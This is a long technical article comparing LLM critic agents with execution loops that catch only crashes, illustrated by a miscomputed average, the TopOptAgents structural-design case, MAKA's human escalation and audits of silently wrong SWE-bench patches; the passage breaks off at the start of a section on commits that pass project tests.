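# Critic agents that check finished LLM results against the request, compared with loops that only catch syntax and runtime errors

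## What an execution loop can see and what a critic can see

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write code. Given a sales table and a question about it, a model will write a short program whose output is meant to answer the question. In an agent system, software around the model runs the program, passes the output back and lets the model try again, often several times, before the user sees anything. Larger systems divide the work among several agents, each usually a model call with its own instructions. For example, one agent turns the request into a specification, another writes a plan, and a third writes the code.

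The generator is the agent that produces the code, analysis or design. The simplest safeguard is an execution loop, which runs the generated code and returns any syntax error or runtime exception to the generator for repair. Some systems add a critic to catch failures that produce no error message. The critic is a model call or agent that judges the finished result against the request and says what to revise. In the critic loop, the result is judged and revised repeatedly until the critic approves it or the system reaches a limit. The revision instruction can go to whichever upstream agent, meaning one that acted earlier in the workflow, made the mistake, as in the structural design system described in *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (Park and Chung, 2026).

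### A wrong average that runs

The following example is constructed. A shop has a table of four orders. Customer A placed three of them, for 20, 40 and 60, and customer B placed one, for 180. The user asks for the average spending per customer. A spent 120 in total and B spent 180, so the answer is 150. The generator writes this line of Python:

`orders["amount"].mean()`

The line adds up the four amounts, divides by four and returns 75, which is the average order. A correct version totals the orders by customer before averaging:

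`orders.groupby("customer")["amount"].sum().mean()`

One figure is twice the other because customers have placed two orders each on average. The two match only when every customer has ordered exactly once.

Mistakes of this kind occur in real systems. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) audits database queries that models wrote from plain-language questions and classifies 288 errors of meaning. Wrong filters are the largest category, with 129 errors. The two categories closest to the shop example are wrong aggregates, with 31, and wrong groupings, with 30.

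### Four levels of check

The lowest level of checking is whether the code parses. A parser checks the program's text against the language's grammar and uses no other information. It rejects a missing bracket but accepts `orders["ammount"].mean()`, because a misspelt column name is still grammatical.

The next check is whether the code runs. The interpreter now has the real table, so the misspelt column raises an exception, and the message contains the name that does not exist, which is usually enough for the generator to fix it. Type mismatches, divisions by zero and timeouts also show up at this stage. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a working loop of this sort. It starts only when a query produces an execution error, makes a single repair attempt, and uses separate prompts for timeouts, for tables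 or columns that do not exist, and for general faults such as bad syntax. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote simple queries directly, the loop raised the share returning exactly the right rows from 0.84 to 0.94. On medium-difficulty queries, the same model's share was only 0.44, even with the loop and a more elaborate generation method. Some of those failures may be queries that one repair attempt could not fix, but a query that runs and returns the wrong stars never triggers the loop.

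The shop's faulty line also passes the checks at this level. It is a silent error, meaning the result is wrong but there is no exception, missing file or other sign of failure.

Tests are the third level, and the first with any information about what the program is for. A test pairs an input with the output the program should give. A test with the four orders above and an expected answer of 150 catches the faulty line at once. But if the test data contain only one order of 100 from A and one of 200 from B, both versions of the code return 150, and the faulty one passes. If the author of the test misreads the request in the same way as the generator did, the four-order test will have an expected answer of 75, and the correct program will fail. Even a good set of tests covers finitely many inputs, and as Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*, passing all of them guarantees nothing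 about the rest. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes tests in open-source projects that developers wrote to validate one specific change, so a correct solution that takes a different approach may fail them.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives some evidence of how often code passes its tests without doing what people wanted. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-generated code changes meant to resolve real reported issues. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for their own strictness (they accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted). That figure overstates how often a result passes its tests but clearly fails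 to do what was asked, because some rejections were for poor style or damage to other code rather than failure to fix the reported problem. The agents were also from 2024 and 2025, and had no chance to respond to feedback.

The fourth level is whether the result answers the request, which no parser or interpreter can determine. *TAHOE* (2026), which describes a system for writing database queries, states that the compiler finds syntax errors, but that detecting a query that runs and returns the wrong data, for instance because it aggregates over the wrong scope, requires either known correct answers or a human. A critic is an attempt to do without both by having a model compare the result with the request.

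Parts of the comparison can be mechanical. *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) runs a syntax check, then an execution check, then a set of rules that look for particular constructs in the query, such as the function `AVG()` when the question contains the word "average". Rules catch some errors of meaning, and *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies its rules while the analysis is still under way. But in the shop example, a rule about wording would accept the faulty line, which contains `AVG()` when translated into a database query, and reject a correct query that divides total spending by the number of customers.

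### What the critic has to be given

A critic that receives only "75" cannot tell that anything is wrong. Adding the request barely helps, since 75 is a believable figure for average spending per customer. If the critic also has the code, it can notice that nothing groups the orders by customer. If it has the table too, it can add up each customer's orders, get 120 and 180, and send back a specific instruction to total by customer before averaging. The critic may be the same model that wrote the faulty line, but it now has a finished result and a question about that result, whereas an execution loop calls on the model only when the code raises an error.

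The table may still not be enough if its labels are vague. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) studied questions about Indian mutual funds. In one case, GPT-4.1 had to give the net inflow into equity funds, and a lookup tool returned a record with a field named "growth" and the value 84,955. The model reported a net inflow of Rs. 84,955 crore, but that figure was the month's change in assets. The true inflow was Rs. 29,329 crore. A check of the answer against the data would pass it, because the number is there. An AI judge caught mislabelled figures of this kind only when the researchers gave it a short data dictionary explaining what each field meant. It is therefore hard to describe how good a critic is without saying what its designers let it read.

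### Intent, and what no critic can recover

"Intent" here means what the user wanted, as far as the request and the conventions of the field reveal it, since a critic has no other evidence. In the shop example, an analyst following convention would normally take "spending per customer" to mean each customer's total. But a manager might use the same words to mean each customer's average order, which is 40 for A and 180 for B. A critic that has only the request cannot tell which of the two the manager meant.

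Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. Keeping one copy of each number gives 1, 2, 3, 4. Removing every number that occurs more than once gives 1, 3, 4. Both readings are reasonable, and Lahiri concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Many terms in data analysis are ambiguous in the same way. *ConDABench* (2025) gives the example of an "efficiency ratio", which a model treats as output divided by input when the user meant a different formula.

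In the mutual-fund study, the judge still passed answers that had silently adopted one reading of a vague question. Each figure was right under some reading, so the judge may not have missed a wrong number, but the answers should have said which reading they used. This suggests that a critic can help with a vague request by insisting that the answer state its interpretation or that the system ask the user. Asking does seem to help, since only the user has the missing information. Lahiri reports on TiCoder, a system that finds inputs on which candidate programs disagree and has the user approve or reject the resulting tests. In a small study with 15 professional developers, the rate at which they correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 percent.

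### Two ways to stop

The loops also differ in what ends them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) separates the Generator-Critic pattern, which ends on a judgement of quality, from the Self-Heal Loop, which continues until an external check such as a test suite or runtime probe passes. Of the four levels above, parsing, running and testing are external checks, while asking whether the result answers the request is a judgement of quality.

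When a deterministic check passes, we know exactly what it has established, but that may be very little. For example, a loop that waits for the shop's code to run without error will stop at 75 and deliver it. A critic can judge anything in the request, but it can also approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, and without a threshold or budget the revisions may go back and forth indefinitely. In May 2026, Huang and Zhou revised their scheme to treat Generator-Critic as a short chain, arguing that production systems usually settle after one or two rounds of criticism. Their categories overlap somewhat, since one Generator-Critic variant takes its feedback from a test suite or a calculator.

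### Where the two loops came from

Both lines of work go back to 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023) had a single model produce an answer, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but mathematics scores barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. The models had trouble recognising wrong answers. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics problems was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

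*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-Debugging, which is in part an execution loop because it runs the code and returns unit test results where there are tests. For database queries, which had no tests, the model explains its query in words and compares the explanation with the question. In the paper's example, the question asks which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status. The first query joins the two conditions with OR, so it returns customers who have either. The model finds the error through the comparison and substitutes AND, but this requires a single order to have both statuses, so the query returns an empty table. A third query finds the two groups of customers separately and correctly returns those who appear in both. All three queries run without error. The same model generated and criticized the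 queries, and the gain was modest, at 2 to 3 percent on the Spider benchmark of database questions and 9 percent on its hardest problems. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) later distinguished feedback from a program's final output or error message from feedback on its intermediate states, so an execution loop may return much more than an error message.

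*AgentCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with three parts: a programmer, a test designer and a test executor. The test designer works from the requirements without seeing the code, because tests that a model writes straight after the code, in the same conversation, tend to repeat the code's mistakes. The executor is an ordinary script that runs the tests and sends failures back to the programmer until every test passes or the loop reaches its limit.

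Park and Chung cite AgentCoder when they say that existing systems mainly deal with errors that arise during generation, such as syntax mistakes and runtime exceptions. AgentCoder handles those, but it also runs functional tests. A test designer that had read "average spending per customer" correctly would have written 150 as the expected result and caught the faulty line. The distinction between loops that catch crashes and critics that catch misunderstandings is therefore less sharp in practice. AgentCoder uses a deterministic check to decide when to stop, but its tests depend on a model's reading of the request. With GPT-4, 89.6 percent of the generated tests were accurate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. An inaccurate test can send correct code back for repair.

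## A case report: the critic in an automated structural design system

TopOptAgents, Park and Chung's system, has an execution loop and a critic loop in the same workflow, so a reader can see which failures get past the first loop and how the second handles them. Park and Chung's criticism that earlier systems mainly repair generation errors also applies to some engineering systems that have a critic agent. Those systems do much less to assess the finished design or revise it in response. In *AutoSiMP*, Yang, Wang and Wang (2026) similarly describe one of them as a physics-simulation system whose retry loop corrects syntax failures, solver misconfiguration and runtime exceptions.

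### The design problem

Topology optimization works out where a structural part should have material and where it should be empty. The engineer specifies the part's outline, its supports, the loads on it and usually a limit on how much of the outline the material may fill. A program divides the outline into small elements and assigns each one a density between 0, for empty, and 1, for solid. It then simulates how the part bends, calculates how changing each density would affect the result, and adjusts the densities. It repeats these steps, often hundreds of times, until the design stops changing, or "converges". The usual aim is to minimise compliance, which measures how far the part gives under its load, so the design with the lowest compliance is the stiffest.

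Intermediate densities are a problem because a workshop cannot make an element that is 40 percent steel. The standard method makes them inefficient by having an element's stiffness rise with a power of its density. With an exponent of 3, an element at half density uses half the material but supplies only about an eighth of the stiffness.

*Large Language Models as Optimization Controllers* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2026) explains two other settings that come up in the Critic's work. The filter radius sets how far around each element the program averages densities. This averaging prevents checkerboards, patterns of alternating solid and empty elements that come from the numerical method and have no physical meaning. The projection sharpness, written β, sets how strongly a later step pushes the averaged densities towards 0 or 1. With the threshold at 0.5, an averaged density of 0.6 becomes 0.61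 when β is 1, 0.83 when β is 8 and 0.998 when β is 32. Programs usually raise β gradually, because raising it before a coherent layout has formed locks the design into a poor solution.

A bad filter radius or β, or a load in the wrong place, doesn't necessarily cause an exception. A misplaced load can produce a good design for a different load.

### Before the code and during the run

TopOptAgents divides the work among six agents that call language models and an ordinary script called the Executor. The Scientist turns the user's request into a structured specification, with the objective, the constraints, the supports and loads, and any numerical settings the user left out. The Validator checks the specification, and the Planner breaks the programming into separate functions. The Coder writes a single Python program, the Executor runs it, and the Reviewer examines how the run went. Finally,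 the Critic judges the finished design.

The first of the three correction loops runs between the Validator and the Scientist, before any code exists. The Validator compares the specification with the user's request and looks for missing values and likely numerical problems, partly with a predefined function that checks, for example, the filter radius against the element size. The Validator fixes simple faults itself and returns harder ones to the Scientist.

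Park and Chung give an example of each, both involving an L-shaped part that the user wanted to load at the top corner of the right edge of its horizontal arm. That corner is at x = 1.0, y = 0.4. The Scientist put the load at x = 0.6, and the Validator moved it to x = 1.0 and shortened the stretch of edge it acted on. The specification then went to the Planner, even though the corrected load runs from y = 0.25 to y = 0.35 and still stops short of the corner.

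In the other example, the load overlapped a region that was supposed to be empty, where a force has nothing to act on. The Validator could not fix this, so it reported to the Scientist which part of the edge was available. The Scientist moved the load to heights between 0.3375 and 0.4, right up to the corner.

The loop between the Reviewer and the Coder is an execution loop, except that the program must produce all the expected output files as well as run without error. In one case, the Coder called a function that does not exist in FEniCS, the simulation library it was using. The Reviewer read the error message, saw that the program did not need that line and told the Coder to delete it. In another case, the Reviewer's suggested repair led to a new error, which the next run exposed, but the loop eventually produced a working program. An execution loop can tolerate this kind of bad advice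 because the interpreter tests every revision independently of the Reviewer.

### What the Critic reads and what it returns

The Critic receives the user's original prompt, the Scientist's specification, the Planner's task list, the latest code, and images of the result. This is nearly everything the shop example in the previous section required. The images show the part's layout and plots of the optimization's progress, so Park and Chung use GPT-4o, which can read images, as the Critic.

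The Critic checks four criteria in order of priority. The first is output validity, meaning that the files exist and have non-trivial content. The second is problem formulation, meaning that the objective, constraints, supports, loads and derivative calculations match the problem the user posed. The third is convergence, which the Critic judges from the plots, the number of iterations and the solver's reported reason for stopping. The last is design quality. The Critic checks that the material is connected and that the layout is clearly solid or empty, and its instructions can direct it to look for known defects such as grey regions, checkerboards and very thin members. This order makes sense because adjusting the filter is of little use if the design is for the wrong load.

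The Critic's verdict has four fields: an evaluation, the fix to make first, the agent that should retry, and a correction strategy for that agent. If several criteria fail, the Critic acts on the one with the highest priority. It can send corrections to the Scientist, the Planner or the Coder, so the work can restart from the specification, the plan or the program. The Critic then checks each new result until it approves one.

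Under its prompt, the Scientist must respond to such a correction by applying only the targeted fixes and modifying the existing specification rather than writing a new one. This keeps the rest of a mostly correct specification from changing while one fault is fixed. The Scientist must also use the user's request as context but give the Critic's corrections priority, so a mistaken correction takes precedence over what the user asked for. The Validator offers some protection by comparing the revised specification with the request. After that, the Critic itself is the next to check its advice, whereas the Reviewer's advice is always tested by the interpreter.

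### Four reported catches

In the Critic's first reported catch, the user had asked for a limit on volume, meaning the share of the outline that material may fill. The specification instead limited the von Mises stress, a standard measure of how close a metal is to yielding. The optimization converged without a runtime error, so the execution loop had nothing to repair, and the Validator also missed the substitution. Without the volume limit, nothing in the formulation held the design to the amount of material the user had allowed. The Critic recorded a failure of problem formulation and sent the case back to the Scientist.

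The second error the critic caught was a load placed in the middle of the right edge, when the user had asked for it at the upper-right end of the arm. This design had also converged. The fault resembles the one the Validator partly repaired in the earlier example, though Park and Chung do not say whether both come from the same run.

The other two problems the Critic caught affected the quality of the design. In one, the filter radius was too small relative to the elements, which produced a checkerboard layout. The Critic recognised the pattern in the image and called for a larger radius. In the other, β had increased too slowly to push the densities to 0 or 1, which left large grey areas. The Critic revised the schedule so that β rose more steeply in the later iterations, and the next design had distinct solid and empty regions. The timing of this change matters because raising β early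 is risky.

Park and Chung argue that each loop alone has access to the information at its stage, so a loop at one stage cannot reliably correct a fault from another. The checkerboard and the grey regions fit this argument well, because neither exists until the optimization has run. The wrong constraint and the misplaced load fit it less well, because both were already in the specification, and the Validator's first task is to check the specification against the request. For these errors the Critic provided a second check, with a different model and more information, and a better Validator could have caught them before the optimization ran.

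Detecting the quality defects may not require a language model. Yang and colleagues built AutoSiMP for the same kind of design problem, and it checks its results with calculations that take little compute and give the same result every time. One check is a greyness index, which averages ρ(1 − ρ) over all elements, where ρ is an element's density, and multiplies the average by 4. The index is 0 when every element is solid or empty and 1 when every element has a density of 0.5. A design fails if its index is above 0.15. AutoSiMP also checks whether solid material connects the supports to the loads, compares the volume with the target, and tests for convergence and for a late deterioration in compliance. It calculates a checkerboard index too, but only for information, so a bad value does not trigger a retry.

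These checks cannot compare the design with the request. On one of AutoSiMP's ten test problems, an L-shaped bracket, the language model that set up the problem put the load at a different height from the one in the expert's version. The resulting design had 119 percent more compliance. Yet all ten of the model's set-ups, including the bracket, passed every required check at the first attempt when AutoSiMP used its fixed schedule for settings such as β. The bracket's specification also scored six out of six for matching fields because it had the expected format. Yang and colleagues point out that the design was valid for the load it was given, and that the request, which described a horizontal load at "mid-right", could be read in more than one way. Their remedy is to show the user a drawing of the problem before the optimization starts, so the user can drag the load to the right place.

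The argument for using a language model as the critic therefore rests mainly on the wrong constraint and the misplaced load. Catching these errors requires reading the English request and deciding whether the design problem matches it.

The four examples do not show how often the Critic succeeds. Park and Chung chose them as illustrations and do not report how many wrong designs the Critic approved or how many good ones it sent back, so readers cannot calculate its detection and repair rates. Checkerboards and grey regions are among the best-documented defects in the field, and Park and Chung acknowledge a limit here, suggesting that what the Critic can recognise depends on what was common in its model's training data.

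### Ten runs per problem

Park and Chung tested the system on three problems, which they chose to range from familiar to obscure. The first, a cantilever (a beam held at one end), is the standard tutorial example, and many published programs solve it. The second, the MBB beam, is also a standard problem, but they moved its load from the lower-right corner to the middle of the right edge, a variant that is rarely documented. The third was an L-shaped beam, for which the system had to minimise stress rather than compliance. Published code for stress problems is scarce, and stress concentrates at the inner corner of the L, which makes the calculation sensitive to small changes in the set-up.

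In April 2026, they compared the system with GPT-5.4 Thinking, a commercial reasoning model. Each method had 10 independent sessions per problem, and GPT-5.4 Thinking had a single attempt in each session. A session succeeded if the optimization converged to a valid design that matched the problem. Non-convergence, numerical instability, code errors and a mismatch with the user's request all counted as failures.

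A single pass was enough for the cantilever. On the MBB beam, the baseline succeeded in 80 percent of sessions and TopOptAgents in 100 percent. On the L-shaped beam, the baseline succeeded in 10 percent and TopOptAgents in 80 percent, but TopOptAgents needed up to 12 retries.

With so few sessions, the MBB result could easily be chance. Two of the twenty sessions failed, both with the baseline, and two failures placed at random would fall under the same method 47 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.47). The difference on the L-shaped beam is much harder to attribute to chance. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would appear about once in 180 such experiments (p = 0.0055). The size of the gain is still uncertain, because eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent (95 percent confidence interval).

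The table of retries has some smaller inconsistencies. According to the text, the cantilever needed no refinement, but the table shows refinement in 10 percent of its sessions, with a maximum of one retry. For the L-shaped beam, the table lists a minimum of two retries, which would mean that every session involved refinement, but it also lists refinement in only 80 percent of sessions. The minimum might cover only sessions with at least one retry, but then it could not be zero for the other two problems. These discrepancies hardly affect the main result, but they make it difficult to use the retry counts to measure how much work the loops did, particularly since the table does not separate the Critic's retries from those of the other two loops.

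### Why the gain cannot be credited to the Critic

The L-shaped result is good evidence that the whole system does better than one attempt by GPT-5.4 Thinking on that problem. It doesn't show what a critic adds to a system that already has an execution loop. Testing that would require running TopOptAgents with the Critic switched off and everything else unchanged, and Park and Chung report no such ablation. In *TO-Agents*, Stewart, Chen and Ahmed (2026) compared the full pipeline of a related system with a version that lacked visual and historical feedback. That is closer to the right experiment, but it changes more than the critic.

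Park and Chung attribute the MBB improvement to the other two loops, in which the Validator and Scientist dealt with inconsistent supports and loads, and the Reviewer and Coder dealt with errors in the code. All three loops contributed on the L-shaped beam. The baseline's failures there included inconsistent supports and loads, unstable optimization and systems of equations with no unique solution. An execution loop or a check of the specification might well catch some of these faults, but the baseline had neither. It did not receive the error message from its own program, so part of the gap may simply come from the benefit of a second attempt after a crash.

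The agents also had help that Park and Chung do not report giving to the baseline. The Coder's prompt contained a skeleton program for the cantilever problem, with the simulation library and the optimizer already in place. When a request mentioned stress, the system added reference material to the Scientist's prompt on standard ways to smooth the stress calculation and combine many local stresses into one number. This lengthened the prompt from an estimated 737 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 5,834. The material applied to the L-shaped beam, the problem on which the system showed its largest gain.

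The models also differed, but this probably favored the baseline, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking. The system used older models: GPT-5.1 for the Coder, GPT-4o for the Critic, and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4.1-mini for the remaining agents. Winning with older models is to the system's credit, but the models, prompts, reference material and all three loops changed at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

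TopOptAgents failed in two sessions on the L-shaped beam. The workflow is supposed to end only when the Critic approves, so either the Critic approved a wrong design or the session broke off before approval. A false approval would be more worrying, because the user would receive the design with a report containing the Critic's favourable evaluation. Park and Chung do not say which happened, who decided whether a session had succeeded, or whether that person knew which method had produced the design.

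### A critic that can hand the case to a person

TopOptAgents has no stated limit on the number of revisions. If the Critic keeps rejecting a design that the other agents cannot fix, the published description gives no way to end the loop except for the Critic to approve the design eventually. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system that recommends adjustments to the machining of titanium rotor blades, where a bad recommendation can ruin a blade or a cutting tool. MAKA's critic receives the user's question, a candidate answer and the current state of the work. It can accept the answer, send it back for revision or, unlike the Critic in TopOptAgents, escalate it to a person.

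MAKA's critic accepts an answer only if it passes four kinds of check. The answer must address the question, and every number in it must come from an identifiable output of a calculation tool. Every claim drawn from MAKA's database of machining knowledge must refer to a specific entry, and the recommended adjustments must be physically plausible and within safety limits. The critic may also calculate an overall quality score between 0 and 1, but a high score cannot make up for a failed check. In TopOptAgents, a single model makes the equivalent decision by judging four criteria, two of them largely from pictures. MAKA's requirement about numbers would miss some errors that matter here, because a number can come from a real tool output and still answer a different question, as in the mutual-fund example in the previous section.

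For a revision, the critic chooses which agent acts next and writes its instruction, much as in TopOptAgents, but the process ends differently. Each question has a limit, L, on how many times the critic may run, though Hoang and colleagues do not give its value. If the answer still fails a check when the critic reaches the limit, the critic must escalate to a person and cannot force an acceptance. The person then receives the candidate recommendation, a list of the failed checks and a statement of the minimum further information the system needs. A person can also overrule the critic, and the system records this.

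| | TopOptAgents | AutoSiMP | MAKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the decision | A model's judgement on four criteria | Five calculated checks | Four kinds of explicit check |
| Possible decisions | Approve, or retry with a chosen agent | Pass, or retry with new settings | Accept, revise or escalate |
| Limit on retries | None stated; 12 was the most in the tests | 2 | A budget, L, of unstated size |
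| Outcome at the limit | Not applicable | Returns the design with the lowest compliance so far | Gives the case to a person |

AutoSiMP's rule guarantees that it will stop, but the design it returns may have failed a check. TopOptAgents involves the user only after the Critic has approved the design. The user can then comment on it, for instance with a request to "add a hole", which goes to the Scientist for another round. This helps when the user notices a problem or changes their mind, whereas escalation covers cases where the system itself has evidence that something is wrong. Escalation doesn't catch wrong answers that pass every check, although in MAKA a person also reviews the accepted recommendations.

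Hoang and colleagues also compared runs with and without the critic, a comparison that is missing for TopOptAgents. They gave 75 questions to each of six openly available models, once with the critic and once without, which made 450 pairs of runs. To give the critic something to repair, they removed some of the first step's hints about which tools a question required, with a default probability of 0.3 for each hint. This affected 423 of the pairs. They then scored the choice of tools by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that is high only when a run calls most of the required tools and few unnecessary ones. The average was 0.29 without the critic and 0.67 with it. In 61 percent of the affected pairs, the run without the critic missed at least one required tool and the run with it missed none.

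The figures for the model GPT-OSS-20b cannot be right as printed. Hoang and colleagues report an average gain of 0.41 in F1 but an improvement in only 35 percent of pairs. F1 can rise by at most 1 in any pair, so the average gain could not have been more than 0.35. They may have swapped the labels of two models in one of the lists. Either way, every model improved on average, and the overall effect is large.

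The experiment shows that a critic with the power to order repairs can recover from a missing step, at least when the researchers have removed the step themselves. It provides less evidence about misunderstood requests, because the score records whether a run called the right tools, and a run could do that and still reach a wrong recommendation. The runs without a critic also had no explicit repair stage, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the critic's judgement from the effect of another attempt. A third group of runs, with a simple retry whenever a required input was missing, would have helped separate them.

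## Audits of failed runs: how often errors are silent

In the MAKA experiment, the researchers caused the failures by removing hints. In ordinary use, a critic's potential benefit depends on how often agents fail on their own and how many of those failures an execution loop would miss. Audits of failed runs can estimate both and identify the kinds of mistake, but they can't show that a critic would have caught them, because the audited systems mostly ran without one.

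### Syntax errors have become rare

Syntax errors, which an execution loop handles best, are now less common. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had models write the specifications and other annotations needed to verify 110 programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. GPT-4, from 2023, made syntax errors (including type errors) in 27 percent of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, made them in 1 percent.

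The two models come from different companies and the task is unusual, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary code. But Opus 4.5 solved only 46 percent of the programs at its first attempt, and a parser would have accepted nearly all of its failures. The Dafny verifier, a kind of tool most software lacks, rejected them, and with its error messages the model solved 96 percent of the programs within ten attempts.

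### Submitting a patch and fixing the bug

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often agents deliver something that doesn't work. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues reported to open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code, then submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). Tests that the agent cannot see then check whether the patch resolves the issue.

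Mehta took ten tasks from each of five projects and had four models attempt every task five times, for 250 runs per model. All four used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands and read their output. The models could therefore run their own code and see any error messages before submitting.

Mehta defines a "silent semantic failure" as a task on which a model submitted a patch in all five runs, but none of the patches was correct.

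| Model | Runs with a patch submitted | Runs resolved | Silent semantic failures (of 50 tasks) | Share of failed runs on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Ranking the models only by how often they finished would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini resolved more issues. Gemini's failures were often easy to notice. On one task, all five of its runs repeated the same search commands until they reached the 250-step limit, without editing anything.

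The definition leaves out some failures that a user would experience as silent. A user usually sees only one run, and a wrong patch looks just as finished when another run would have succeeded. If we count every failed run that ended with a patch, the rates in the table imply roughly 470 silent failures out of 556, or 85 percent. The share was 100 percent for GPT-5 and about 40 percent for Gemini.

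This 85 percent is an upper limit on what an execution loop would miss. Mehta calls a failure silent when the agent's run looks complete, but the submitted code may still raise an exception. A loop that ran the project's existing tests before accepting a patch might have caught some of these failures.

The agent program also affects results. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, tested three small open models on 100 tasks from the same benchmark. One of them, Devstral-Small, resolved 54 tasks with the program OpenHands but only 22 with mini-SWE-agent. Mehta's rates might differ if the same models ran in another program.

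### The same misreading, five times

Mehta's most useful finding for the design of critics is that wrong patches for the same task tend to resemble each other. The average textual overlap among silent failures, where 1 means identical patches, ranged from 0.18 for Claude to 0.39 for Gemini, compared with 0.01 for patches for different tasks. Mehta concludes that the model repeats the same misreading each time rather than making random slips.

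That comparison somewhat favors the conclusion, since patches for different tasks usually change different files and would have little text in common anyway. GPT-5's patches were also about as similar across all tasks (0.29) as on the tasks where it failed silently (0.27), so it seems to repeat its correct answers just as much. The outcomes are better evidence, because on almost every task either all five runs succeeded or all five failed, which is hard to explain by random slips. Running the agent several times and trusting the most common answer would therefore do little to catch these errors.

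The models also tended to fail on the same tasks. Mehta's reported overlap implies that 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures were also silent failures for Llama 4, though Llama failed so often that chance alone would produce an overlap of 12 or 13. There were eight tasks that no model solved in any run. If several models misread a request in the same way, a critic built on one of them may misread it that way too.

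One of Mehta's examples shows that it can be hard to say what counts as a misreading. Astropy, an astronomy library, was silently converting a certain kind of array whenever a user added it to a table, and the official fix deletes the conversion. In all five of their runs, Claude and GPT-5 each left the conversion in place and added a warning about a future change. None of the ten patches passed. But the annotated copy of the issue in *Asking What Matters* (2026) shows that the issue had proposed adding such a warning first and removing the conversion in version 5.2. The agents had made the first change, but the tests required the second. A critic that compared these patches with the issue could reasonably have approved them.

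### Prompts before the edit

Mehta tried two prompts that might prevent misreadings by making the agent think about the request before it changes any code. The first told the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its plan for the fix. With this prompt, GPT-5's resolve rate rose from 44.4 to 46.0 percent, and Claude's fell from 65.2 to 64.8 percent. The second, which Mehta tried only on GPT-5, told the agent to write and run a small failing test first. GPT-5 then resolved 44.0 percent, compared with 44.4 percent without the prompt.

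With the second prompt, GPT-5 gained 4 to 6 percentage points on three of the projects and lost 8 to 10 on the other two, so the effects cancelled out. Its average run grew from 10.5 to 17.2 steps, and its silent semantic failures fell from 19 tasks to 16.

These results are only weak evidence against critics because both prompts take effect before there is a finished patch to inspect. An agent that has misread the issue will also probably repeat the misreading in its plan or test. Mehta leaves checks on the agent's own finished work to future research.

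### Fixing bugs that are already fixed

In a further test, Mehta applied the official fix before each run and then gave the agent the original bug report. The agent should have found that the bug no longer occurred and submitted nothing. Each of the four models had 50 runs across ten tasks. In 60 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model, the agent edited code that was already correct. GPT-5 had the lowest rate.

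Mehta doesn't report how many of these edits broke something, and a bug report is a strong hint that something needs fixing. A generator is in much the same position when a critic rejects its correct result. It receives a confident description of a fault that doesn't exist, and Mehta's results suggest it would usually change the code.

### When the tests are wrong

All of these counts treat the hidden tests as the standard of correctness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 percent of the problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution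 that uses another name fails.

The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. At the same rate, about eight of Mehta's 50 tasks would be flawed. These would tend to look like silent semantic failures, because every run on them would submit a patch that fails the tests. Some of the agents' apparent misreadings may therefore be correct solutions that the tests reject. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in the successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are also broken.

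The tests also pass some incorrect patches. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an automated auditor that wrote new tests for patches that had passed all of SWE-bench Verified's own tests. A new test counted only if the official fix passed it and the agent's patch failed it. The auditor found such a test for 26.8 percent of the patches.

Stricter tests find real silent errors, but they also reject some correct patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examines 90 patches that had passed the original tests. A stricter suite had rejected 60 of them, but eight of those turned out to be correct. Seven had failed because a test demanded a detail of the official fix that the issue didn't specify, and the eighth because the test was broken. Of the 30 patches that passed both suites, three turned out to be wrong.

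### Commits that pass the project's tests

Having people inspect the results avoids part of this problem. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took 212 small changes that developers had made to eight open-source C projects. They gave each of three models the affected file and the developer's description of the change, and allowed one attempt at writing the new code. They ran the projects' tests where they could, and two doctoral students then judged every result by hand.

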